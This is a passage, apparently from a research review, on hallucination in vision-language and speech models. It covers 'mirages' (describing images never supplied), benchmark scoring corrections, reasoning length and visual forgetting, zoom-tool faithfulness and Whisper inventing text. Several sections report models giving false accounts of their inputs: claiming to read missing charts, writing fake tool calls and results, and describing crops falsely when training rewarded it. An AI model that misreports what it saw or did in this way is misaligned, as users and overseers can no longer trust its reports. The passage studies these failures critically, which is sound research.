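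A correction that gains G points on altered pictures and loses L points on ordinary ones improves overall accuracy only when the share of altered pictures exceeds L/(G + L). For LLaVA's multiple-choice answers, that threshold is about 23% with NoLan and 5% with selective calibration. The 5% figure is rough because it is based on a loss of 0.4 points, which is one picture out of 230.

The yes/no gains are less reliable than the multiple-choice ones. Without an image, a model may tend to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question's content, in which case the method corrects for the wrong thing. When the researchers reversed the order of the two claims in a question, some of the gains disappeared or became losses. The method also needs a fixed list of answers and access to the model's probabilities, so it cannot correct free descriptions or work with a chatbot that returns only text. It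 does almost nothing about invented objects, changing just 17 of 9,000 answers on POPE.

Further training can also reduce the bias. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on VLMBias's altered animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on its other subjects were smaller and less consistent. Models whose developers had trained them to point at objects did even better on the altered animals. Moondream-2B, with only 2 billion parameters, scored 74.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for the five leading models. But it scored only 1.8% on the altered game boards and 0% on the patterned grids. Both kinds of training are multimodal, so the strength of the bias depends partly on what a model learns to do with pictures.

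## Describing images that were never supplied

When an image is missing, anything a model says about its contents comes from the model's prior and the wording of the question. Images can easily go missing because people forget attachments and uploads fail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that leading models often describe the missing image instead of saying that it is absent. They define a mirage as a description of a non-existent image that gives no sign of uncertainty and no hint that the image is hypothetical.

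Mirages differ from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model adds false details to something real. In a mirage, the model invents the evidence itself, though its conclusion may still be correct. If a model reports pneumonia on an X-ray it never received, and the patient does have pneumonia, the diagnosis is true but the description of the X-ray is made up.

### Two hundred questions without images

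To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates and satellite views. Each question refers to an image. One, for example, is about the type of fracture visible in "this chest X-ray". They gave the models only the text and did not mention that the image was missing. The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

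The inventions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed microscopic features to support its answer. Gemini 3 Pro identified a newspaper's language as Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another. Repeating a question and comparing the answers would therefore expose some mirages, but not those where the model's prior is strong enough to produce the same answer every time.

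The 60% figure is best read as the share of responses in which the model failed to signal a problem. The researchers had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted a response as a mirage if it did neither. General advice on how to recognise a fracture would count as a mirage, even though it describes no image. But a detailed description of a non-existent X-ray would not count if the model added that it was unsure of the diagnosis.

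Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a kind of instruction common in tests of VLMs, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Models detected the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps than through the API, the interface that other software uses, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage. That line is false, so the test partly measures whether a model accepts false information in the prompt. It is still realistic, because software that adds such a line automatically could do so even when the upload has failed.

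### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues examined medical mirages more closely in one model, Gemini 3 Pro. They asked it to describe an image and give a final diagnosis for a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times, each time stating that one image was attached.

"Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A likely reason is that the images doctors publish and discuss tend to show disease, so a model trained on this material is more likely to name a disease when asked for a diagnosis. The prompt's wording may also contribute, since asking for a "final diagnosis" implies that there is something to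 diagnose.

The bias towards disease may not hold for other models or questions. In one example from the 200-question test, GPT-5 wrote a full radiology report on a non-existent chest X-ray and reported no abnormalities. An invented normal result could do more harm than an invented disease, because a false alarm usually leads to another examination, while false reassurance may not.

### The mirage score

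A model's answer can also be right without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed the images and video frames from six published tests of visual understanding and compared the results with those on the complete tests:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Averaged over the six tests, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The researchers also claim that, for every model and test, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added or, equivalently, that every mirage score is above 0.5.

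But the score gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 75% of yes/no questions correctly with the images and 50% without them. Its mirage score is 0.67, even though tossing a coin would also give 50%. Subtracting the chance rate c from both figures corrects for this:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

GPT-5.1, for example, answered 829 of the 1,730 questions (47.9%) in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level subjects, without the images. It scored 76.0% with them, so its mirage score is 0.63. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, which makes the chance rate 25%. Correcting for chance lowers the score to 22.9/51.0, or 0.45. The text contributes 22.9 points beyond chance, less than the 28.1 the images add, so the claim no longer holds for this model and test. It would hold if the questions had six or more options.

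The same calculation is possible for nine pairs of model and test. The other two tests are MedXpertQA-MM (medical exam questions) and MicroVQA (questions about microscope images). Both have up to five options per question, so the table uses a chance rate of 20%.

| Test | Model | Correct without images (%) | Correct with images (%) | Mirage score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
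| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
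| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Two of the mirage scores are below 0.5 even before the correction, which contradicts the claim. The counts behind them come from a different part of the study, so they may belong to a separate run. After the correction, four of the nine scores are below 0.5, including all three for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on every test. It may have been better at using the images, or have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

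Even the corrected score measures only what a model can do without the image. When the image is supplied, the model may read the answer from it even if it could have worked out the answer from the text. Some of the text, such as a written description of a patient's case, is also legitimate evidence. High scores without images are therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in the tests than of a lack of visual ability in the models.

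### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The most striking evidence of that weakness comes from a text-only model. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, also without X-rays, the model beat all the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% higher on average than radiologists.

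This does not mean that the model can diagnose disease, because it was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and could learn which answers tend to be right from how the questions and options were written. That knowledge would be useless for real patients, since their diagnosis doesn't come from a list of options.

The model also wrote explanations that resembled those of models that had the X-rays. A language model can therefore learn to produce convincing accounts of what an image shows by training only on the text that accompanies images. This fits the concern about Tu and colleagues' control experiment, in which the text-only training taught a model to give definite answers about scenes it could not see.

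### Claiming to see and admitting to guess

Asadi and colleagues say a model is in mirage mode when it answers a visual question without the image and without being told that the image is missing. They compared this with an explicit guessing mode, in which they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. They tested GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, and it was less accurate in guessing mode on all three. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23 subjects, higher in guessing mode for five, and equal for two.

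If the two modes were equally good, a split as uneven as 23 to 5 would occur about one time in a thousand, so the difference is probably real. Asadi and colleagues think the model reasons cautiously from the question when it is explicitly guessing, but also draws on patterns in the test that people cannot easily spot when it behaves as though an image exists. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two of the tests rose when the prompt named the test, which suggests that models learn such patterns.

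However, besides telling the model that the image was missing, the researchers' guessing prompt required a written reason and contradicted an earlier instruction to answer from the image provided. Either the required reason or the contradiction might have lowered the accuracy, and the researchers tested only one model this way.

Grading that counts only right answers already rewards guessing over saying "I can't tell". Here, pretending to see the image also earned more points than guessing openly, so training on such questions could reward pretending.

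The comparison also affects how researchers build tests. They often ask a model to guess the answers without the images, then remove the questions it gets right. If models do better when they are not told that the image is missing, this method will leave in some questions that models can answer from the text alone.

### Removing questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly in mirage mode. The researchers then restore the images and compare the models on the remaining questions. With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

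B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions, but lucky guesses account for much of that. If every question required its image and three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ of the questions, or 49%. With four options, the figure is 58%. B-Clean would remove all of these questions even though nothing was wrong with them.

The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret, because B-Clean keeps only the questions that the model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after this filtering, which is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. If GPT-5.1 repeats the answer it gave without the image, it will be wrong again, so a score below chance suggests that it often did this. But the filter may also select harder questions. Asadi and colleagues warn that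 the new scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

The ranking changed on two of the three tests, though narrowly. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points, but on the filtered version it trailed by 1.1 points, or about five questions. The loss of its clear lead is a more reliable finding than the reversal.

### Training models to admit that input is missing

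Models usually have an incentive to guess, but rewarding them for admitting that something is missing can sharply reduce these errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including questions about an image that was not available, and rewarded it for honestly saying that it could not complete them.

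OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version and an earlier model, o3, on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, after removing all the charts. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of GPT-5's. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes claiming to have read a value off a missing chart, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

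GPT-5 had learned to detect a missing chart, but its training seems to have worked best on problems close to those it covered. When a web-browsing tool was broken, the deception rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5. On AbstentionBench, a broader collection of unanswerable and poorly specified questions, the share that the model rightly declined to answer rose only from 44% to 53%.

The improvement did not last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the company reports these results for CharXiv without charts, in per cent:

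| Format demands | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Lenient | 34.1 | 54 |

According to OpenAI, some prompts had strict demands, such as "Only output an integer", and GPT-5.2 put following instructions ahead of declining to answer. This explains the difference between 88.8% and 54%, but not the rise from 34.1% to 54% under lenient demands. GPT-5.1 did equally well under strict and lenient demands. An answer of "7" to a question about a missing chart contains no invented description, but a person or program that receives it cannot tell that it is baseless.

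These figures may not be comparable with the earlier 9% and 87%. OpenAI describes the later test as measuring whether the model "attempts an answer", and a response such as "I can't see the chart, but my guess is 7" is an attempt without being deceptive. However, OpenAI still labels the later results "deception rate", so the grading may have changed less than the description suggests. The safest comparison is between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which appear in the same table.

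Average rates can hide this problem. In the same table, OpenAI's monitors found deception in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT traffic, yet GPT-5.2 did worse when charts were missing.

OpenAI's later reports do not show whether its models have improved again. The text of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives no result for missing images, and neither the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists such a test in its contents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related case, in which the model needs a search tool that is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but a model can get worse with missing images while hardly changing with broken tools. This happened with GPT-5.2, whose rate for broken browsing tools was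 9.1%, compared with 9.4% for GPT-5.1.

### Missing attachments and missing tools

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test for what the company calls input hallucinations. In the test, 500 prompts request tasks that require a tool the model lacks, such as running code or querying a database. Another 500 leave out necessary context. They may mention a missing attachment, contain an unfilled blank, or refer to a conversation that never took place.

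Mythos Preview had the lowest hallucination rate of the Claude models on both sets. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is exaggerated, because Anthropic chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. The attachments are also not specifically images, so the results are weak evidence about mirages in particular.

Models can also invent inputs other than images. Anthropic found that when a tool was missing, earlier models often wrote out a fake request to it and a fake result. Mythos Preview consistently reported that the tool was missing and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

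Developers can also guard against missing input with checks outside the model. The simplest is for the software to confirm that a file has arrived before it sends the question. Asadi and colleagues describe a more elaborate check from a companion study of heart diagnosis, in which a controlling program compares a model's answer with the one it gives without the image. If the two hardly differ, the program treats the answer as suspect. This reduced the whole system's mirage rate to zero, although its component models still produced mirages.

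### Text shortcuts and false internal images

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, argue that mirages have two causes, which they call textual bias and spurious images. In textual bias, the model works out an answer from clues in the question without using visual information. With a spurious image, the question leads the model to form a false visual representation in its internal vectors, and the model then answers as if it had seen a picture. The difference would affect the remedy, since removing clues from the questions would do nothing about spurious images.

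The researchers studied answers that two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, gave when they had the image. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model, without the image, gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it instead said that it could not answer or was unsure. These labels are only a rough guide, because a model may use the image when it has one and still give the same answer when it doesn't.

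Next, they trained probes to predict the label from the models' internal vectors. To stop the probes from relying on the topic of the question, they had another model reword each question four times and kept only the questions for which some wordings led to a mirage-like answer and others did not. These questions show that light rewording can determine whether a model's answer mentions that an image is missing.

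On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, the probes were 75% accurate for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, against 50% for guessing. A simple classifier given only the wording of the answers scored 62% and 59%, so the internal vectors contained some additional information. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes beat the word classifier by about 1 to 12 points. The gap was smallest for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where the probes scored 68.0% and the word classifier 66.7%.

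Ben-Levi and colleagues base the case for two causes on differences between the tests. They measure how much the text of a question helps a model with

PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

The Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) is positive when the question makes the right answer more probable than an empty prompt does. Ovis averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If PHI uses natural logarithms, the typical MMMU-Pro question made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable, and the typical VQA-RAD question made it about a third less probable.

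The text of VQA-RAD questions therefore did not help Ovis, but Ovis still produced mirage-like answers to them. Another model classified 98% of the mirage-like VQA-RAD examples as questions that a person could not answer without the image. The figure was 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, while those on the other tests come from both causes.

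This inference is weak. Many VQA-RAD questions need only a yes or no, and VLMs often lean towards one of these answers. A model asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia can answer "yes" because of this bias, without forming an internal picture of a lung. The researchers also found no detectable sign of mirages in the image encoder or the connector, so a false image, if there is one, would have to form inside the language model. Probe accuracy did not improve when they trained only on questions from the other two tests that seemed to require an image, although separating the two causes should have helped. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the division as a hypothesis and say confirming it would require changing the internal vectors and observing the effect on the answers.

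### A new failure or an old habit

Asadi and colleagues attribute mirages to training on images and text together, in which a model can often produce the right answer without using the image. This explains why models rely on text clues, but not fully why they describe an image that isn't there. Another cause may be that questions about "this X-ray" in multimodal training data nearly always come with an X-ray, so training includes few examples in which the right response is to ask for the image.

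The other evidence suggests that this behavior predates multimodal training. The 3-billion-parameter model wrote about X-rays without ever having processed an image. Claude models invented the results of database queries, which involve no perception. Anthropic also tests models on made-up theories and concepts. It counts a model as inconsistent if the model denies that a concept exists when asked directly but accepts it when asked how people typically apply it. This is like denying that a batter is wearing a cap and then describing the cap's logo, but with text alone. Some speech-recognition systems also produce words from silence. In all these cases, the request assumes that something exists, and the model responds as if it does.

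OpenAI's results also show that multimodal training does not make the failure inevitable. o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 all accept images, but they differ greatly in how often their answers acknowledge that a chart is missing. Much of that difference probably comes from what OpenAI rewarded in later training.

Questions about missing images offer an unusually good way to measure the effect of multimodal training. Most errors about pictures have no text-only baseline, but these questions contain only text, so researchers could give the same 200 questions to a VLM and to the language model it was built on. If the language model usually replied that it could not see an image and the VLM described one, multimodal training would have replaced a correct response with a confabulation. If both described one, the confabulation would have come from the language model. Asadi and colleagues call for controlled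 training experiments, but neither they nor Ben-Levi and colleagues made this comparison.

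## Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could correct a prior, because a model that lists a dog's legs one by one may count the fifth. It could also strengthen a prior, because the model predicts each new word from the image and all the text so far, and the text keeps growing while the image stays the same size. If the model writes early on that the dog has four legs, its later sentences may build on that error.

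*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they came from. All eight did worse overall on five tests of perception and hallucination. They also gave less attention to the image and more to the user's instructions, a shift that *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also reports.

The reasoning models write longer answers and have also had extra training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Most of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and the rewarded ones become more probable. This training may have damaged perception directly, as visual tuning damaged Llama3's arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues kept the reasoning format but left out the reasoning, the reasoning models did even worse, so the written reasoning is probably not the whole cause.

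### Making the same model reason for longer

Liu and colleagues therefore varied the length of reasoning within a model in three ways. They set a limit on the number of tokens, they added the word "Wait" to make the model continue, and they steered its internal vectors:

new vector = old vector + α × (average for long reasoning − average for short reasoning)

A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose and then fell. It peaked at a longer length for mathematical problems than for questions that mainly test perception.

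To score this trade-off, the researchers measured reasoning accuracy (R) and perception accuracy (H) at several lengths, rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, and sorted the results by R. Their score, RH-AUC, is the area under the resulting curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Suppose R takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 while H falls from 1 to 0.8 to 0. The area is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. If H had dropped to 0.2 at the middle point, the area would be only 0.35.

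Nine models had RH-AUC scores between 0.46 and 0.63, and the highest-scoring, Ocean-R1-7B, also wrote the shortest reasoning. But RH-AUC is a poor measure of how often a model hallucinates. ThinkLite-VL-7B scored higher than OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception (63.3% to 59.2%) and reasoning (50.4% to 48.9%), yet had a lower RH-AUC (0.52 to 0.54).

### Long answers and hard questions

On VLMBias, the test with altered animals, logos and game boards, Vo and colleagues grouped three reasoning models' answers by length. Accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens to about 40%, then declined. They describe the decline as overthinking, but it could also arise because models tend to write more about harder questions.

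Comparing the accuracy of longer and shorter answers can mislead. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right after 100 tokens of reasoning. On hard questions, it gets 20% right without reasoning and 30% right after 500 tokens. Its longer answers are then much less accurate than its shorter ones, even though reasoning helped with the hard questions.

The bias rate kept falling as reasoning got longer, even after accuracy peaked. Past that peak, the models gave the usual number less often but other wrong numbers more often. That doesn't look like a prior growing stronger, although difficulty could affect this pattern as well. One of the models, o3, used no reasoning tokens in 36.1% of cases.

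Comparisons between models are also inconclusive. On altered chess positions, the three reasoning models in the main VLMBias test scored 27% to 44%, and the other two models scored about 9%. On altered animals, all three reasoning models scored below 1%, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 9.5%.

A better design compares the same model's answers to the same questions with and without reasoning. Alzahrani and colleagues did this with four models on CounterCount. With reasoning, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions and by 4.6 points when the models had to supply the number themselves. The share of answers giving the usual number fell by 3.2 and 4.1 points, respectively. Reasoning therefore weakened the prior slightly, though the models also used sampling when they reasoned and greedy decoding when they did not.

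The same kind of switch had the opposite effect when the question contained a false assumption. In *PVFH-Bench* (2026), reasoning lowered the average accuracy of five models from 60.93% to 40.16% on questions that presuppose an absent object. False assumptions led to longer reasoning, in which the models could elaborate on the object instead of rejecting it, much like a model that describes the logo on a cap no one is wearing.

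Liu and colleagues also kept the questions fixed, so the rise and fall they found is better evidence than the VLMBias curve. But they calculated the steering direction from long and short answers to the test questions, and the long answers may have come mostly from hard questions. Adding that direction could therefore make a model behave as if it were uncertain, as well as making it write more.

### Stopping the reasoning early

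In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's answer to a question changes as it reasons. They let three models reason normally, then cut the reasoning off at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Early reasoning improved accuracy, but the gains then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on vision, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

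The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the errors of one model, Vision-R1. Misreadings of the image (perception errors) made up 55.23% and faulty logic 33.05%. The researchers call an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. They report a figure of 32.35% for recoverable perception errors and say that most perception errors were recoverable. These claims are consistent only if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would make about 59% of perception errors recoverable.

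"Recoverable" is a generous standard, because a model that guessed at random at each of five stopping points on a four-option question would be right at least once 76% of the time. The measure also leaves out questions where further reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. The drop of about two points is a better estimate of the net harm.

### Visual forgetting

Tian and colleagues attribute the harm to visual forgetting, in which a model relies less on the image as its reasoning gets longer. In the example they examined, attention to the image fell to almost nothing by the end of the reasoning. To test whether this mattered, they reinserted the image at four points. Attention to it rose sharply, and final accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image," which added no visual information, also helped, but less.

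Their training remedy, VAPO, checks whether the model can still use the image while it reasons. GPT-5 writes true and false statements about each training picture without seeing the question. Training then interrupts the reasoning at 20 random points and asks the model whether one of these statements is true. Each check has the weight

weight = exp(1.5 × position in the reasoning)

where the position runs from 0 to 1, so a check at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The model receives this extra reward only if its final answer is right, which discourages it from improving its score by writing trivially short reasoning.

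The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.4 on HallusionBench, compared with 49.5 for Vision-R1 and 50.0 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It averaged 63.1 on four general tests, while the best earlier reasoning model averaged 59.9. Average accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of checks from zero to 20, so the gain doesn't come only from the training questions. Two of the three earlier reasoning models also beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, so training a model to reason does not always make it hallucinate more.

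*Remember-R1* (2026) describes another reinforcement-learning remedy. Attention to the image still declined after this training, but more slowly.

A model that pays little attention to the image may still have the evidence, since it may already have copied what it needs into its text and internal vectors. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* by deleting the whole image from the memory of eight models partway through their answers. Deleting it after 50 tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on HallusionBench, 3.2 on MMStar and 12.3 on LogicVista, a test of visual logic problems. On LogicVista, waiting until 200 tokens reduced the loss to 1.7 points. Later deletions on HallusionBench reveal little, because most answers had apparently ended by then.

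These models made little use of the image late in their answers. They may no longer have needed it, or they may have been neglecting it. Removing the image doesn't show which, because its removal wouldn't affect a model that was already ignoring it. Tian and colleagues' reinsertion experiment is a better test of neglect, and its gain of 1.5% suggests that neglect causes some errors, but not most of them.

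### Associative steps in the reasoning

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) argue that declining attention to the image cannot be what distinguishes reasoning models, because ordinary VLMs have the same problem. They attribute the reasoning models' hallucinations to divergent thinking, in which the model follows associations instead of describing the picture. GPT-5 and three human annotators labelled the steps written by R1-Onevision-7B. The hallucination rate was about five times higher in divergent steps than in normal ones.

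This is plausible, but part of the result follows from how the steps are labeled, because a step that goes beyond the picture has more opportunity to contradict it. Associative steps may also come later in the reasoning. If so, the effects of length and divergence would be hard to separate without comparing both kinds of step at the same position.

Ma and colleagues also found that the more objects the model's reasoning named that weren't in a picture, the more its answer did, with a correlation above 0.96. Hard pictures could cause errors in both, but the model probably also copied errors from its reasoning. As it wrote the answer, less than 4% of the attention it divided between image and reasoning went to the image. *Seeing Through the Chain* found that most, but not all, false statements in the reasoning reached the answer.

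To detect divergent steps, Ma and colleagues calculate a "visual entropy" for each candidate word:

E(word) = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ / log m

m is the number of image patches, and pᵢ is the probability that the model's vector for patch i implies for the word. They treat a high value as a sign that the model is uncertain about the image. When the value passes a threshold, they multiply each candidate word's probability by exp(−αE), which favours words with lower entropy.

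For the reasoning model GRIT-3B, this method reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image from 23.8% to 16.0%, while visual contrastive decoding reduced it to 20.4%. The model's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 77.5% to 79.8%. Because the method still lets the model reason at length, these gains suggest that the content of the reasoning matters as well as the amount.

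### Zooming in while reasoning

Some models can crop and enlarge part of the image while they reason, which gives them new visual evidence instead of more text. The first results were modest. On VLMBias, access to image tools raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 23.18% to 25.08%, partly because the model used them on just 29.66% of questions.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether models use the crops they request. They compared direct answers with answers after zooming, then secretly replaced every requested crop with one from a random part of the image. These are the results on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, in per cent correct:

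| Model | Direct answer | With zooming | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |

DeepEyes did equally well whatever the crop showed, so it wasn't relying on the crops to answer. The last three models did rely on them, and their accuracy fell sharply when the crops were wrong. Part of this drop occurred because the models often identified a crop as wrong and requested others until they reached the limit. But accuracy stayed well below normal even when the researchers forced a final answer.

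Zooming helped most on VisualProbe, a harder test, where Mini-o3 gained 21.3 points. On another test, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 3.7 points. Even on V*, nearly all of Qwen3-VL-8B's gain came from the 21% of attempts in which a crop was informative and the model stopped at a sensible point.

These accuracy figures do not measure whether the models describe their crops truthfully. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing a model's first crop with one that did or did not contain the object in question. DeepEyes described the object as present in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it, and PixelReasoner did so in 56.9%. CodeV described the object as absent in 87.9% of the crops that showed it. The models still had the full image, so they could answer correctly while describing the crop falsely.

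Training made this confabulation worse in DeepEyes. When Zhao and colleagues repeated its reinforcement learning, its rate of false sightings rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. They attribute the increase in false sightings to the model's growing ability to answer from the full picture, which let it earn the reward whether or not it had read the crop correctly.

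The proposed remedy is to train only on questions for which the correct crop still improves the current model's accuracy, along with pictures in which the relevant detail is hidden and the right response is that the question is unanswerable. The resulting model, FaithTWI, reported seeing the object in 2.2% of the crops that lacked it and missed it in 8.7% of those that showed it. When it chose its own crops, false reports rose to 18.2%, compared with 94.1% for DeepEyes.

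FaithTWI also scored 70.7% on HaloQuest, a hallucination test, compared with 62.2% for CodeV. Both models zoom in on parts of the image, so the difference reflects how they learned to use those crops.

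## Hearing speech and sounds that are not in the recording

Recordings often contain stretches without speech. Speakers pause, and a microphone may stay on after everyone has left the room. Unlike a missing image, which is a fault the model should point out, silence is a normal input, and its correct transcript is empty. Speech recognition is therefore a good test of whether a model can refrain from inventing something.

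### Sentences that Whisper invented

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser, in September 2022. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder writes the transcript word by word, much as a language model does. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it to transcribe 13,140 short segments of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed the segments in April 2023 and again in May, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said.

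Researchers found that Whisper had invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true rate was probably higher, since their method compared two transcripts of each segment and missed any invention that was the same in both. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence or a made-up family relationship.

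Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed, because non-speech made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the other recordings. In their statistical model, increasing the non-speech share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.28. Pauses therefore matter, but they do little to predict which segments will contain invented text. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were 42.4% non-speech, compared with 40.6% for those without.

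These figures are now largely out of date. By December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments, probably because OpenAI had updated it. The researchers also tried the 187 segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI. They found no comparable inventions and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other services.

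Later studies found the same failure elsewhere. In *HALAS* (2026), which uses very difficult audio, every recogniser tested invented text, at rates from 21.4% to 43.8%. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, reports that four recent recognisers, including a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise-only files. Recognisers invent text much less often when speech is clear. According to *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B rarely invented text for parliamentary speeches but did so up to 20% of the time for noisier telephone conversations.

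### Where the stock phrases come from

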